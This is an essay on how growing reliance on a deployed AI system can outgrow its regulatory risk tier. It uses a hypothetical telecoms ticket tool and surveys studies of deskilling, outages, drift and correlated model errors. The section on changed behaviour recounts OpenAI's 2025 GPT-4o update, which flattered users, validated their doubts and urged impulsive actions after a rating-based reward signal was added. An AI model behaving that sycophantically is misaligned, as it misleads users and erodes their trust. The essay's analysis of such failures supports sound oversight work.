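# When reliance on a deployed AI system outgrows its risk tier

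## Risk tiers, and how a correct tier can become wrong

A risk tier is a category of expected harm to which a legislator, regulator or company assigns an AI system. Each tier carries its own duties, which determine how much testing, documentation and oversight the system gets. The best-known scheme is the European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law with four tiers. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* summarizes the law as prohibiting uses whose risk is unacceptable, regulating high-risk uses tightly, requiring transparency for limited-risk uses and leaving minimal-risk uses largely alone. Ebers (2024), in *Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, states the principle as "the higher the risk, the stricter the rules." Most AI applications fall into the lower tiers. *Risk levels*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives spam filters, product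 suggestions and customer service chatbots as examples.

A system usually gets its risk tier when it first goes into use, or shortly before. A tier that was right then can be wrong three years later. The cause is easy to see when the provider (the organisation that supplies the system) has installed a stronger model, or the deployer (the organisation that uses it in its work) has found a new use for the system. It is harder to see when the system has not changed but people, software and working routines have come to rely on it so heavily that its failure would now do far more damage.

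### Purpose, capability and reach

The AI Act's definition of risk, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, combines the probability of a harm with its severity. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) calls this combination the level of risk and shows that older industries set numerical limits on it. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. The UK nuclear regulator treats the risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year and as broadly acceptable below one in a million.

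Nobody can yet produce figures like these for AI with much confidence. Koessler and colleagues consider estimates of AI risk too unreliable to be the sole basis for decisions, and they point out that the AI Act does not define its categories by likelihood and severity. Rule-makers instead use a proxy, an observable feature of the system that should rise and fall with expected harm. The usual proxies are purpose, capability and reach.

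The AI Act assigns most of its tiers by a system's "intended purpose", meaning the use that the provider has in mind and describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The same model can therefore fall into several tiers. *The risk of an AI system*, a post on the Commission's Futurium discussion site, compares a model that summarises internal notes with the same model ranking job applicants. An error in the notes wastes somebody's time, but an error in the ranking can keep a person out of work, and employment is among the areas on the Act's high-risk list. Ebers objects that such a list classifies uses by the typical case, and that nobody assesses the concrete risk. He worries mainly about over-regulation, for instance of a tool that only finds duplicate records but operates in a listed sector. A fixed list can also under-regulate, when a typically harmless use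 has become dangerous in one particular place.

Capability is what a model can do, regardless of how people use it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's internal scheme for dangerous capabilities, has High and Critical thresholds. One way for a model to reach Critical for cybersecurity is to be able to find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them without human help. In August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule this out for a forthcoming model, Astra. It tightened security around the model and paused internal work that fell short of the new controls. In September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach Critical. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached only High.

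Reach is the number of users. The EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms and search engines, puts extra duties on services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT joined that group as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* put its EU audience at 159 million a month, more than three times the threshold. ChatGPT has until January 2027 to meet the extra duties, which include assessing and reducing risks to minors, elections and public security.

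Reach is a poor measure of reliance. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, defines reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model. It expressly sets aside the use of models in critical settings such as infrastructure, healthcare and finance. Both choices are sensible for a study of how a biased model might shift the opinions of millions. But a count of direct users does not show what they would do if the model became unavailable, and it leaves out people who rely on the model without using it themselves. A day-long outage of a chatbot with a huge casual audience might cause mostly irritation, while losing a tool with a few dozen users inside one company might be more serious.

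### A tool that sorts fault tickets

In a hypothetical example, a telecoms operator receives 2,000 fault tickets a day, reporting dead lines, failing equipment and similar problems. It adopts an AI tool that puts urgent tickets first and sends each one to the right team. At launch the operator employs 20 clerks who can each sort 100 tickets a day by hand, so they can take over the whole load if the tool breaks. The work would be duller for a few days and perhaps a little slower. A low risk tier is therefore correct, and draft guidance from the European Commission likewise treats trouble-ticket management as having no direct safety function.

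Three years later, 3 of those clerks remain, and together they can sort 300 tickets a day, or 15 per cent of the load. Field engineers now learn of faults only through the tool, including faults on the lines that carry emergency calls. Rival operators have adopted tools that use the same model, so a defect in it could affect several networks in the same week.

The tool's code has not changed since the first day, and it still receives 2,000 tickets and sorts them about as well as it ever did. An assessor who rechecked the three proxies would find the same purpose, the same capability and a slight increase in the model's reach, since rivals use it too. A handful of telecoms companies is still far below any threshold for user numbers, and people who dial an emergency number do not count as users of the tool.

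Yet expected harm, the likelihood of a failure times its severity, has gone up. The tool may be no more likely to fail on a given day than it was at launch, but a failure would now be more severe. On the first day of an outage, 1,700 tickets would go unsorted, and one of them might concern a line that somebody needs to call an ambulance. Every proxy for expected harm has stayed the same or nearly the same.

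*From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) comes close to this problem. It argues that tiers presuppose firm boundaries around a system, and that a model with low risk in isolation may produce high-risk outcomes inside a larger chain of decisions. Its examples of what upsets a classification are mostly things people do to systems, such as repurposing, recombining and redeploying them. The operator did hardly any of that to its ticket tool. Most of the change happened because clerks left and the operator did not replace them.

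### Four other ways for a tier to be wrong

Growing dependence is easy to confuse with other changes that need different remedies. If an office no longer has enough clerks to work without a model, it needs to hire more, because retraining the model won't replace them. Hiring won't help if the problem is a dangerously capable model. Each kind of change can be identified with a single question.

| What has gone wrong | Test | The ticket tool after three years |
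|---|---|---|
| New use (function creep) | Is anyone using the system for a job outside its original purpose? | No. It sorts fault tickets, as before. |
| More capable version | Can the system do something that it could not do when it got its tier? | No. The model and the code are the same. |
| Declining accuracy (model drift) | Does the system make more mistakes on today's inputs than it did at launch? | No. Its accuracy has held. |
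| Wrong from the start | Was the tier already a mistake on the facts of launch day? | No. Twenty clerks could sort all 2,000 tickets. |
| Growing dependence | Would losing the system do more harm now than at launch, although the system and its job are the same? | Yes. Three clerks can sort 300 tickets. |

These answers are clean because the case is invented. Each test has an awkward edge in practice.

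Function creep is the closest related concept. Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, narrows its common meaning, the expansion of a system beyond its original purposes, to an "imperceptibly transformative", and therefore contestable, change in a data-processing system's proper activity. Dependence can also build up without anyone noticing, but it need not change that activity. The tool is still doing the same thing when it sorts tickets with fewer clerks in the building. If managers began to use its records to rate the performance of field engineers, its proper activity would change, and so would the purpose on which the tier rests.

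The emergency lines are a less clear example, because a tool that handles faults on them has arguably taken on a new job. Whether it has depends on the provider's original documentation. If the documentation covered the operator's fault tickets generally, tickets about emergency lines fall within the intended purpose. If it excluded safety-critical lines, the operator has gone outside that purpose and the case is function creep. Even without the emergency lines, the operator would still have engineers who hear of faults by only one route and too few clerks to take over if that route failed.

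A more capable version is easy to spot when the provider gives it a new name and evaluates it before release, as OpenAI did with Astra. But providers also change models without renaming them. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) tested four language models in September 2025 by having them decide whether to fund startups whose founders differed only in name and university. A year later, the providers had retired two of the models, a third was no longer available through the same access route, and the fourth had kept its name but showed a significantly different pattern of bias. Facchini separates "version drift", where the provider alters how it serves the same model, from "product drift", where the provider replaces or removes the model behind the name. Neither necessarily makes a model more capable, but an operator who truthfully reports "we changed nothing" may still be using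 a model that has changed. Attributing a rise in risk to dependence alone therefore requires a record of which model has been running.

With model drift the system stays still and the world moves. Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, distinguish three forms, all of which the ticket tool could meet:

- **Covariate shift** is a change in the inputs while the right answer for any given input stays the same. Customers start to report faults on a router that did not exist when the provider trained the model.
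- **Label shift** is a change in the mix of right answers. After some stormy winters, a larger share of tickets belongs with the team that repairs overhead lines.
- **Concept drift** is a change in the right answer for the same input. The operator hands street-cabinet faults to a different team, and a ticket that used to go to one depot should now go to another.

Holzinger and Colletti trained models on data up to a cut-off date and tested them on later material, using school portraits, product reviews and scientific abstracts. Performance fell as the time gap widened. The models that were most accurate on data from their training period tended to decline fastest.

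Drift and dependence can occur together, which is dangerous because a tool may get worse just as the people who would have noticed leave. But dependence can also grow without drift, and if anything, steady accuracy encourages it. An employer would not dismiss 17 clerks if its tool kept sending engineers to the wrong street. Ordinary monitoring can therefore miss the problem. In a March 2026 report, NIST, the US standards institute, sorted the monitoring of deployed AI systems into six categories, the first of which covers whether the system continues to work as intended. The ticket tool would have passed that check in every month of the three years.

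A tier can also be wrong from the start. Ebers argues that risk-based rules must allow for this, because nobody can reliably assess a new technology's risks in advance, and that regulators should re-evaluate systems throughout their lives and correct the category where necessary. For the ticket tool, it seems more accurate to say that the tier was right at launch and to ask what should prompt a review. One could fairly object that companies buy sorting tools to employ fewer sorters, so a careful assessor should have foreseen the clerks' departure and allowed for it. But that reasoning would put almost every promising labour-saving tool in a high tier on its first day, based on a staffing forecast that will often be wrong because some operators keep their clerks.

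Some published schemes do call for reassessment. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which companies can apply to AI agents they build for themselves, calls for it when an agent's capabilities, tooling or deployment context changes. It is unclear whether a shrinking team of clerks counts as a change of deployment context. *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026), a scheme for AI-written code in regulated industries, is more direct. It lists "new strategic dependency" among the events that immediately move a system up a tier, along with security incidents and expansions of scope. But dependency can grow without a distinct event. The ticket tool became critical gradually, as one clerk retired, another moved to billing, and the engineers eventually had no other way to hear about faults.

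The tool's code, purpose and accuracy are the same as at launch, and its tier was right when it was assigned. But reliance on the tool has grown, and an outage that used to be a nuisance could now cut people off from emergency services. What should happen to the tier when only reliance has changed?

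## What dependence is and how it builds up

A rule-maker needs a way to tell how much reliance there is before deciding whether growing reliance should raise a system's tier. Dependence is how much harm dependents would suffer if a system stopped working or changed, given what they could use instead. A dependent is a person, organisation or piece of software whose work relies on the system, directly or through an intermediary. The telecoms operator's field engineers are direct dependents of its ticket tool, and an ambulance service is an indirect one because it can only answer calls from working phone lines.

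### Withdrawal loss

Withdrawal loss puts a figure on dependence. It is the harm over a stated period after dependents lose a system, compared with the harm if the system had continued to work:

withdrawal loss over T days = harm over T days without the system − harm over the same T days with it

The subtraction accounts for the harm a system does even when it works. The ticket tool sends a few faults to the wrong team even when it is working normally, and those mistakes don't count as harm from losing it.

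When the system is unavailable, the harm depends on how well people cope. They cope better if the system has high substitutability, meaning they can switch to an alternative quickly, cheaply and completely. They also cope better if they have a fallback, which is a staffed, tested and ready way to do the work without the system.

Suppose the operator loses its tool for five days, no other tool is available, and its clerks have to sort by hand.

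| | Tickets arriving per day | Manual capacity per day | Unsorted per day | Backlog after five days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Three years later | 2,000 | 300 | 1,700 | 8,500 |

The size of a backlog only roughly indicates harm, which depends on which tickets are waiting and for how long. The clerks can't take the urgent tickets first, because they relied on the tool to identify them. Adding up the unsorted tickets at the end of each day gives a rough measure of the waiting. The total is 25,500 ticket-days after a five-day outage and 93,500 after a ten-day one, so doubling the length of the outage more than triples the waiting.

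This is why the measure has to specify a period. A bank that loses its fraud filter may suffer most of the damage within hours, while a factory could lose the model that plans its annual maintenance and not notice for a fortnight. The two would rank very differently over one day than over three months.

### Use, trust and contracts

People can use a system constantly and still lose little if it is withdrawn. A copywriter who sends 300 requests a day to one chatbot, but could switch to a rival within hours, has a low withdrawal loss. Having many such users makes a system popular but doesn't change how much each of them would lose.

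*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) recruited frequent users of language models and gave them a questionnaire on practical dependency, scored from 6 to 36. A content creator who used the models more than 20 times a day scored 16, while a private English instructor who used them 6 to 10 times a day scored 26. Because the scores are self-reported, they don't measure what users lose when access is withdrawn, but they are a reason not to infer dependence from a usage log.

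How much people trust a system is also a poor guide to how much they depend on it. One student in the same study complained of having to keep correcting the model's misunderstandings, but doubted they could do a coding task without it. Many people, by contrast, completely trust a pocket calculator for sums they could do on paper.

A contract can tie a customer to a supplier whose product it hardly needs. The operator might owe five years of fees for a tool it could stop using tomorrow. If it had a monthly contract instead, it might cancel the tool and find that nobody can sort the tickets without it. Contract terms affect dependence when they slow a move to an alternative, for example by making it hard to export old tickets.

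### Why benefit is a different quantity

Withdrawal loss is the difference between having a system and losing it after people have rearranged their work around it. A system's benefit is instead measured against never having adopted it. Benefit is still the most tempting substitute for withdrawal loss, because companies already estimate it when they decide what to buy.

If the operator had never bought the tool, it would presumably still employ 20 clerks and sort all 2,000 tickets a day. The tool therefore saves 17 salaries, less its price, but does not increase the number of tickets sorted. If the operator lost the tool now, 1,700 tickets would go unsorted every day. A manager who judged the stakes by the salaries saved would badly underestimate the effect of an outage.

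When both quantities use the same unit, such as tickets sorted per day, a simple identity connects them:

withdrawal loss = benefit + (performance if never adopted − performance after losing the system)

For the operator, this is 1,700 = 0 + (2,000 − 300). The term in brackets is the erosion of people's ability to manage alone. It is zero if everyone can go straight back to the old way of working, positive if staff, skills or procedures have gone, and negative if people have learned something from the system that they can still use when it fails. The evidence is mixed on which of these is typical of AI.

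### How dependence accumulates

The operator never decided to depend on its tool. It made a run of smaller decisions, most of them sensible at the time.

Technical integration usually comes early. In the first month, a clerk pastes the day's tickets into the tool, reads the list that comes back and can ignore it. Then programmers connect the tool to the software that schedules engineers, and later to the software that orders spare parts. Both programs now require the tool's categories and urgency scores. A clerk can still judge that a fault is urgent, but cannot enter that judgement into the scheduling software. Programmers may leave such connections alone until they have to change them. *When the Model Retires* (2026) found that 72 per cent of the code changes that moved open-source applications off retired models came after the shutdown date.

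Managers then redesign the work. Because the tool is fast, they drop the morning call in which the depots went through the overnight faults, and tickets go straight to the engineers' phones. The call was slow and nobody misses it, but it was the other way engineers heard about faults.

This kind of change can happen well before any change in staffing. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, linked surveys of chatbot adoption in Denmark to administrative records of pay and hours. Most employers in the exposed occupations had adopted chatbot initiatives and were reorganising tasks around them. Two years after ChatGPT's launch, however, the effect on earnings and recorded hours was indistinguishable from zero, and the data ruled out effects larger than 2 per cent. Dependence in Denmark up to about the end of 2024 was therefore probably growing more through redesigned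 work than through staff departures.

In the ticket example, most of the backlog comes from the clerks' departures. Each clerk who leaves reduces manual capacity by 100 tickets a day, which adds 500 tickets to the backlog of a five-day outage, so seventeen departures add 8,500. The organization sees the payroll saving every month but notices the missing capacity only during an outage.

The clerks who stay may lose their skill. Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in "Ironies of Automation" (1983), a paper about people who supervise automated industrial plants. Designers automate what they can and leave a supervisor to take over when something goes wrong. But the supervisor gets little practice at the manual work, and the moments that call for a takeover tend to be the difficult ones. Bainbridge also noted that the first supervisors of an automated plant draw on skills from their years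 of running it by hand, and their successors lack that experience. If the operator's 3 remaining clerks now sort at half their old speed, the five-day backlog rises from 8,500 to 9,250.

Fallbacks need upkeep as well as staff. Somebody has to revise the written procedure, keep the phone list current and run occasional drills. Drills are easy to postpone when the tool has not failed in two years, and after several postponements the procedure may refer to a team that no longer exists. The operator may still list manual sorting in its continuity plan even though it is no longer a usable fallback.

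Meanwhile the operator spends money on handsets that display the tool's tickets, training for engineers, and reports built on its categories. This spending pays off only while the operator keeps the tool. Similar spending by other firms makes alternatives scarcer. The economist W. Brian Arthur described this process in a 1989 paper on competing technologies. In his model, adopters arrive one at a time and choose between technologies A and B. Some prefer A and others B, but each technology also becomes more valuable with every adopter, because suppliers improve it and more people know how to use it.

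In Arthur's model of two competing technologies, A and B, each previous adopter adds an amount r to a technology's value. A newcomer whose natural preference for B is worth d will still choose A once A's lead in adopters exceeds d/r. When the lead is large enough to sway even the people who prefer B, everyone who arrives later chooses A, and chance events among the early adopters may have settled the outcome. The subsidy needed to win newcomers back to B also grows with A's lead. Arthur's model describes how people choose a technology, not what happens when they lose one. It is relevant to the ticket tool because if every telecoms contractor learns to work with the same AI model, an operator that loses that model will have fewer alternatives.

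Finally, other people's rules and contracts come to depend on the system. The operator promises business customers that an engineer will have their ticket within an hour, which it can do only with the tool. Taking until the next morning to sort tickets by hand would have been acceptable at launch, but it would now breach the contract. This raises the withdrawal loss even if every clerk is still there.

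### Evidence on lost skill

Medicine offers the most direct test of whether skill fades. Computer-aided detection marks suspicious growths on the screen while a doctor examines the colon. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced it into routine practice, comparing colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before the introduction with those in the three months after. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 19 experienced endoscopists performed 1,443 of these examinations. The share in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

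That six-point drop is an estimate of the term in brackets, because it compares doctors' unaided performance before and after they got used to the system. The estimate is shaky because nobody assigned the examinations to the two periods at random, so the patients may have differed. The data run from September 2021 to March 2022 (Reiss, *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*), so the comparison is roughly between an autumn and a winter. The review's search found no other direct evidence that clinicians lose skill after exposure to AI.

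A later Norwegian trial had a different result. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the AI, while they used it and after they stopped using it. The trial measured the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

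| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced group improved with the AI. Neither group differed significantly between the first phase and the last, but the trial was too small to be conclusive. For the experienced endoscopists, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent, close to the Polish result. Three of the inexperienced endoscopists performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

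Pedersen and colleagues note a difference in design that could reconcile the two studies. The Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations when their unaided detection was lower, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Any loss of skill might therefore be temporary. If so, the Polish figure is the better guide to the first days of an outage, and the Norwegian figure to the months that follow. In a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, unaided detection did not decline. The commentary *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this a "reassuring signal", but Pedersen and colleagues caution that the doctors may simply have improved with time.

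In some jobs, people who lose access to AI still perform better than they did before they had it. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 customer support agents in *Generative AI at Work* and found that an AI assistant raised the number of issues they resolved per hour by 15 per cent on average. During occasional outages, agents who had been using the assistant still outperformed agents who never had, according to NBER's *The Economics of Generative AI*. This makes the term in brackets negative, so the withdrawal loss is smaller than the benefit. It doesn't show that the loss is zero, because the comparison is with agents who never had the assistant.

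*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a randomised experiment with 211 undergraduates, found a similar result. Students who could use AI learned more, and a smaller gain remained after they lost access. They used it most often to have concepts explained. The support assistant similarly suggested answers that an agent could read and remember. A doctor may learn less from a box drawn around a polyp, and a clerk probably learns nothing from a ticket that arrives already sorted.

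### What interruptions reveal

In a 1996 study of a software system for worm geneticists, Susan Leigh Star and Karen Ruhleder wrote that people stop noticing infrastructure while it works and see it when it breaks. This is one reason organisations can be slow to recognise their own dependence. Asking the operator's staff what they rely on might therefore produce a short and misleading list. Researchers have instead studied what happens when people lose access.

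Oh and colleagues asked ten people in South Korea, six of them students, to give up language models for four working days. The participants wrote 200 diary entries about the moments when they wanted to use one. They struggled with ordinary web searches and underestimated how long tasks would take. Some accepted lower standards, such as a graduate student who stopped polishing emails in English. Others put work off until the study ended. Participants were reluctant to ask colleagues for help because they feared being a nuisance, although two found human help more useful than the model's. Several also felt more ownership of work they had done alone.

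The study is better evidence of how people cope without the tools than of how much they lose. Oh and colleagues chose participants for their frequent use and high dependency, so the results do not describe a typical office. But the most dependent people may also have stayed away, since one participant would not have joined if a coding assignment had been due that week. Postponing work is an easy way to cope with an absence that has a known end date, but it would fail quickly for anyone who lost the tools without warning or for good.

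A larger and less voluntary test came in 2023, when a privacy dispute made ChatGPT unavailable in Italy for about four weeks. Two groups of economists and management researchers studied how this affected programmers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, and reached different conclusions.

In *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) compared users in Italy with users in Austria, France and Spain, more than 36,000 people in total, over the four working days before Italy's ChatGPT ban and the first four after it began. They found no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of output, though Italian users closed fewer issues (reports of bugs and other tasks that programmers work through). Less experienced users became more productive, and were about 10 per cent more likely to record some output in the first two working days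 of the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT's faulty code had been slowing these users down.

Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, used 16 weeks of data on 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal. They measured productivity by counting new projects, code changes and proposed changes. In Italy, productivity fell by 6.4 per cent during the ban. Among the quarter of users with the newest accounts, it fell by 15.2 per cent and had not fully recovered four weeks after access returned. More experienced users showed no significant change.

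The longer window can't fully explain the disagreement, because Bonabi and colleagues also find a drop in the first week alone. They count how much each person did in a week, whereas Kreitmeir and Raschky mainly record whether a person did anything on a given day. That daily measure would miss a programmer who kept working but got less done. The two studies also use different comparison countries and define inexperienced users differently.

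The two papers disagree about what programmers could use instead. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that the rival chatbots Claude and Bard were still accessible. Bonabi and colleagues say that no rival was publicly available, and give later European launch dates for both (July 2023 for Bard and May 2024 for Claude). Their account, which gives dates, seems more reliable. GitHub Copilot, a paid coding assistant, did remain available, and some Italians evidently got around the ban, since searches for tools that disguise a user's location jumped within days. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) adds that not all the programmers in Kreitmeir and Raschky's sample may have used ChatGPT. Substitutes, workarounds and non-users would each pull the measured effect towards zero.

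Either way, the Italian results provide little evidence about dependence in 2026. ChatGPT had been public for four months when the ban began. Few employers could have dismissed staff or dropped a fallback because of it by then, so the results mostly reflect the loss of a new convenience.

Outages give researchers a more recent and repeatable test. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, matched a record of AI outages with the activity of traders on the Ethereum blockchain who write programs to profit from, among other things, price differences between exchanges. The blockchain records both the release of new programs and the trades of existing ones, so Wu could see which of the two stopped when AI services failed.

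On the day of an eight-hour disruption at Anthropic or OpenAI, the number of traders releasing a new program fell to 67 per cent of its usual level (95 per cent interval: 49 to 92 per cent). It was 82 per cent the next day and 66 per cent the day after. On the fourth day it appeared to rebound to 123 per cent, although that figure is too uncertain to rule out a return to normal. Over the four days, releases were about 15 per cent below normal, so traders seem to have delayed some of the work and lost the rest. The same group's releases of other kinds of program did not fall significantly, which suggests that the cause was not a general lull.

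The programs already running carried on during outages, and trades that exploit price differences stayed at 99% of their usual level. Forced sales of collateral behind failing loans did drop, but the timing did not fit the outages well, and Wu leaves the cause open.

The blockchain does not show which traders use AI or which of them switched to another provider during an outage. The one-third drop is therefore an average over users and non-users, after any switching. This makes it close to a withdrawal loss in the strict sense, at least for delayed software, though it comes from an unusual group of people and covers only a few days. An assessor who checked only whether these traders' programs kept trading would have found almost no dependence and missed the effect on new programs, part of which appeared two days after the outage.

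## How a widely used model can fail those who rely on it

The Ethereum traders in Wu's study could tell at once when an AI service went down. Other failures are harder to notice. A provider's update can change how a model behaves, and a model can make the same mistake for everyone who relies on it while appearing to work normally. A provider or a government can also end access permanently. An organisation prepared for one of these failures may be unprepared for another, as the telecoms operator would find with its ticket tool.

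| Failure | What the operator would notice | Fallback that helps |
|---|---|---|
| Outage | The tool stops returning tickets for an hour or two | Another provider's model, already connected and tested |
| Changed behaviour | Nothing at first, then oddly sorted tickets | An earlier version, and a regular test that shows when to go back to it |
| Shared error | Nothing, while rivals' tools misfile the same tickets | A check that errs differently, such as a clerk or a simple rule |
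| Withdrawal | A notice, or a tool that never comes back | A replacement that staff and connected software can already work with |

### Outages

Most organisations use large models over the internet, on servers that the provider controls. A request passes through a login system or an API (the connection that other software uses to access the model) before it reaches the machines that run the model. A fault at any of these points, or at the cloud company that hosts them, can look like the same outage to the user.

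An incident at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, shows that an outage can affect some users for much longer than others. According to Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude.ai, API, Claude Code* (2026), the company began investigating at 14:53 UTC on 15 April 2026. The API had recovered by about 15:01, but people could not reliably log in to the Claude website until nearly 16:30. Programmers already logged in to Claude Code, the company's coding tool, could keep working, but colleagues who had logged out could not. Firms whose staff used the website lost about an hour and a half, though those whose software called the model directly might barely have noticed.

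On 28 April, switching to the API did not avoid the problem, because the incident affected the API as well as the website, the developers' console, Claude Code, the office assistant Cowork and Claude for Government. Anthropic's *Claude.ai unavailable and elevated errors on the API* (2026) gives the duration as 78 minutes, from 17:34 to 18:52 UTC. This was a shared failure, meaning a fault that affects many dependents at once because they rely on the same system. The notices mention trouble with logins and authentication, but Anthropic did not give an underlying cause for either incident.

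Figures on how often AI services go down are rough. They usually come from Downdetector, a website where people report that a service isn't working. Its owner, Ookla, counted the days on which US complaints about a service exceeded ten times that service's median. ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* lists 6 such days across four major AI apps in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51, Gemini for 7, Copilot for 3 and ChatGPT for 2.

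Downdetector measures complaints, which depend on how many people are trying to use a service as well as on how often it fails, so its figures don't show that Claude was down twenty times as often as ChatGPT. Claude drew almost no complaints in early 2025 and many more as its use grew. The threshold is also much harder for a big service to reach. ChatGPT's median in April 2026 was 1,166 complaints a day, so it would need more than 11,660 to register, while a service with a median of 50 would need just over 500. Copilot draws far fewer complaints at weekends, which probably reflects office hours more than reliability. Software that calls a model automatically doesn't file complaints, so the count excludes tools like the operator's.

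If tickets arrive evenly around the clock, a 78-minute outage leaves about 108 of them waiting. The operator could switch to a second provider's model if it has already connected and tested one and the two don't share a login system or a cloud host. Otherwise, three clerks could skim the waiting tickets for emergency lines and leave the rest until the tool comes back. Most work can safely wait out a short outage.

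### Changed behaviour

Facchini's tests on startup funding showed that a model's pattern of bias can change while its name stays the same. The best-documented case of such a change is OpenAI's update of 25 April 2025 to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

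The problem came from training, in which OpenAI uses scores called reward signals to push a model towards answers that rate well. For this update it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often like agreeable answers, and OpenAI concluded that the new signal had weakened the main one, which had been limiting the flattery. The company's automated tests and a trial with a small share of users had both looked good. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its launch process and released the update. It began a full reversal on 28 April, which took about a day.

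ChatGPT was answering promptly throughout, so a monitor that checked only whether the service was running would have found nothing wrong. People noticed the problem because the flattery was blatant. But if an update led the ticket tool to rate slow broadband as slightly more urgent than a dead line, the error might continue for weeks before anybody noticed.

The operator needs an earlier version to return to and a way to tell when to switch back. Providers commonly let software customers request a dated version of a model, which should behave much the same until the provider retires it. ChatGPT's ordinary users had no older version to choose in April 2025 and had to wait for OpenAI to restore one. To detect a fault, the operator could keep 500 old tickets with known correct answers and run them through the tool every night. If it usually gets 480 right and one night gets 430, somebody should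 look into it before the morning shift. A second provider's model is less useful here than in an outage, because the operator has no reason to switch until it discovers the fault.

### Shared errors

A model that misclassifies a new type of fault is likely to repeat the error for every operator whose tool relies on it. If twenty clerks sorted the tickets by hand, one clerk's misunderstanding would affect about a twentieth of them, and a colleague might catch it.

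A second copy of the same model offers little protection against the first one's failures. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) ran 18,000 tasks in which one AI agent handed work to another. When both agents used the same model and at least one failed a task, both failed it 90 per cent of the time. The association between their failures weakened when the second agent used a different model, so at least part of the overlap came from sharing a model. Some of it might also have come from the second agent inheriting bad work from the first.

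Different models share mistakes too. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions on another. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong answer among the questions both got wrong. This excludes cases where the models agree because both are right.

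On the first leaderboard, when both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On the second, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them on different designs. Better models will make fewer errors, but a larger share of those that remain may coincide.

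Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which 20 firms each interview the top quarter of applicants. If the firms ranked applicants independently at random, only about 0.3 per cent would get no interview anywhere (0.75 to the power of 20). When the firms ranked them with randomly chosen language models, about 20 per cent got none. Some of these applicants were presumably ones any sensible employer would have turned down, so the gap is not all due to error. But an applicant whom the models underrate gains little by applying to another firm.

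In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) suggests that rival companies' models make the same mistakes because the companies train on much of the same internet text, tune their models on similar human feedback and use the same basic architecture. Spiro had older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google forecast the answers to 568 questions about future events and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Some correlation is unavoidable, since every forecaster tends to miss a surprising event, but Spiro gives a typical range of only 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

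Newer models show the same pattern. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, on 305 multiple-choice questions. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best model alone was right on 90.5 per cent, probably partly because weak models outvoted strong ones. Still, on 98.4 per cent of questions at least one model had the right answer, so the vote sometimes missed a right answer that was available.

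Sometimes no model has the right answer. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, uses β for the share of questions that every model in a pool gets wrong. Any method that chooses among the models' answers, such as voting, can be right on at most 1 − β of the questions. Chen gave 330 maths problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and all 67 failed on the same 17 problems, so β was 5.2 per cent and the ceiling was 94.8 per cent.

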